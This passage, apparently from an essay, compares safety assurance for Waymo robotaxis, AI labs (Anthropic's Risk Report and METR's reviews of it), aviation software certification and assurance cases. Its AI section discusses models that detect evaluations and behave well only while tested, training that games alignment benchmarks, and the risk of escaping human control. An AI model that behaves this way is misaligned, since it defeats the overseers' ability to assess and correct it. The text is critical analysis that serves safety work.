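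Averages also hide differences between types of crash. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that it is hard to draw firm conclusions from miles that earlier versions drove because the software and vehicles change constantly. Reimer accepts human drivers as a starting point but thinks robotaxis will have to become far safer than people to expand.

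A formal proof would have covered only part of the problem. Engineers could plausibly prove that a car's planning software never chooses a path through a lane marked as closed on its internal map, but that proof would still hold if the perception network failed to mark a closed lane and the car drove into it. To have the ban lifted, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect construction zones and emergency vehicles and respond to them safely. A proof could help with the response, but engineers would have to measure how reliably the cars detect these hazards.

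### What AI developers offer

The companies that build the most capable language models have neither proofs nor a record like Waymo's. The kind of catastrophe they are trying to rule out has not happened, so they can't estimate its frequency by counting, and they publish arguments instead.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), released in August, is one of the most detailed. Its section on misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, makes eight main claims. One is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that severe misalignment which shows up in all contexts and which nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Four further claims support this one:

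- Experience with earlier models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
- Experiments with deliberately harmful training suggest that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The particular training these models received is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- The alignment assessment, a set of tests and investigations of the finished models, suggests that it is unlikely.

Several moderately good reasons can add up to a strong case, but only if they don't all fail together. Suppose two tests each miss one misaligned model in ten. If their failures are unrelated, only one such model in a hundred gets past both. But if the tests miss models that recognise they are being tested and behave well, the same models may pass both, and the combined miss rate is still one in ten. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its argument, noting that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company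 believes.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to conclude that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the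 public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues accepted the conclusion that the risk was low but rejected much of the argument for it. A formal methods researcher would recognise the situation, since a property may still hold when a verifier returns "unknown". The reason they give for the low risk is that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, whatever its goals are, which offers no reassurance about a more capable successor.

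METR (2026) had made a similar criticism in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by an earlier model. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, again because models may notice that they are being tested. METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the part of the August report about AI that automates AI research. It agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

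Outsiders can check only part of this reasoning. METR had extensive access to confidential data for the November work, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This concern is legitimate, but the redactions leave the public to trust METR's judgement. Very few people can now take part in the social process that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described.

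In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature, because the companies don't make structured, standardised claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Companies do publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra notes that training may simply have taught the models to do well on them. Cotra doesn't ask for proofs, but like formal methods researchers, who have always done so, she wants a precise claim before anyone starts checking.

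Alignment researchers acknowledge many of these weaknesses. At a workshop the research organisation FAR.AI held in Seoul in July, nearly 200 people heard about evaluations that use a fraction of the computing power available in real use, and benchmarks on which models now outperform the expert graders. The organisers' account, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), concludes that reliability, including the ability to prove that a system is safe, gets too little attention compared with capability.

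The two cultures also differ in what happens when assurance fails. California could revoke Waymo's freeway permits, but Anthropic's main commitments are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company writes and can change. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that the policy's third version dropped Anthropic's promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

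### What aviation regulators accept

An airline can't fly a new type of aircraft until a regulator has certified it. Regulators require that any failure that would destroy a large airliner occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Testing alone can't demonstrate this, since it would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Certification therefore depends heavily on how engineers design, build and check the system.

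The main standard for ordinary aviation software is DO-178C, published in Europe as ED-12C. Developers write requirements, link every piece of code to a requirement, test the code against those requirements, and measure which parts of the code the tests exercise. A supplement, DO-333, allows formal analysis to replace some of the tests. Airbus, for example, used program proofs instead of unit tests for some of the software on the A380. Regulators settled the quarrel in practice years ago by accepting a proof as evidence for a specific objective.

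Neural networks don't fit this scheme. The program that runs a network consists of a few loops that multiply and add, so a single test can exercise almost every line without revealing much about the network's behaviour. Engineers also can't link an individual weight to a requirement, because training sets all the weights together.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed an alternative that it calls learning assurance. Its 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, covers systems that assist people (level 1) and systems that work in a team with them (level 2). More autonomous systems would belong to level 3. Under learning assurance, the developer has to:

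1. define the conditions in which the system will operate, such as the altitudes, weather and types of runway;
2. show that the data cover those conditions completely and in realistic proportions;
3. document the training, and show that the trained model works on data it has not seen and stays stable when its inputs change slightly;
4. check the model again after converting it into the program that will run on the aircraft.

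The second step and much of the third come from machine learning practice. Formal methods are most useful for stability, where a verifier can cover all the small changes to an input that a test can only sample. EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace studied this in a 2023 report on formal methods for learning assurance, using a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. Collins also contributed networks for this kind of task to VNN-COMP, where they were still among the benchmarks that Kaulen and colleagues used in 2025. The concept paper treats formal methods as one way to produce evidence but doesn't require them. It excludes systems that keep learning in use and left reinforcement learning for later, so it doesn't yet cover many of the controllers that formal methods researchers study.

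A concept paper is non-binding guidance, but in November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for trustworthy AI in aviation. A separate industry standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is meant to describe a development process that regulators on both sides of the Atlantic could accept. A joint group from two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE International, was still writing it when EASA's consultation opened. The standard starts with the easier case of networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. Formal analysis is again an option for the applicant, alongside testing and simulation.

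### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use. It starts from a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and links each to evidence. When the subject is safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. British regulators required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, and other industries use them too.

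An assurance case can combine proofs with tests because each claim can have its own kind of evidence. Suppose the makers of the delivery drone claim that it will hit a building on at most one flight in a million. The figures below are invented.

| Claim | Evidence | Chance per flight that the claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| In the model, the shield never lets the drone enter a building cell | Machine-checked proof | 0 |
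| The map shows every building on the route | Aerial survey | 2 in 10 million |
| The wind stays within the limits in the model | Weather records, and a monitor that grounds the drone | 5 in 10 million |
| The drone knows which cell it is in | Sensor tests | 2 in 10 million |

If the drone can hit a building only when at least one of these claims is false, the probability of a collision is at most the sum of the last column, or 9 in 10 million. This holds even if the failures are related, for example because storms also disturb the sensors. All of this risk comes from the assumptions, since the proof adds none. The assumptions are often cheaper to test than the whole drone. A single survey covers every flight in the city, and engineers can test the position sensor on the ground.

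The table also shows a limit of proof, because its total leaves out any failure nobody thought of, such as a motor failing and letting the drone drift into a wall. Anthropic's report needs a separate claim, "Threat modeling is sufficient", for the same reason. Claims of this kind are usually the hardest to support.

Waymo uses crash statistics to measure whether its cars have reduced crashes. Before releasing a new version, it uses a safety case to argue that the version is safe enough to drive without a human, and the crash data are later used to check that argument. This approach is sensible and partly answers Reimer's point about changing software. But it relies mostly on the safety case, and the freeway incidents suggest that the argument for driving through construction zones was incomplete.

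Safety cases can also fail badly. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. Its writers had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the document as paperwork. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, has argued that the format encourages this, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is.

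John Rushby, who spent much of his career developing tools for formal proof, has worked with Robin Bloomfield on a stricter kind of assurance case. They ask its writers to search for defeaters, specific reasons a claim might be false, and to record how they dealt with each one. A defeater for the drone's map might be a crane that went up the day after the survey. Neither a proof about the shield nor a thousand successful flights from the week before would reveal the crane.
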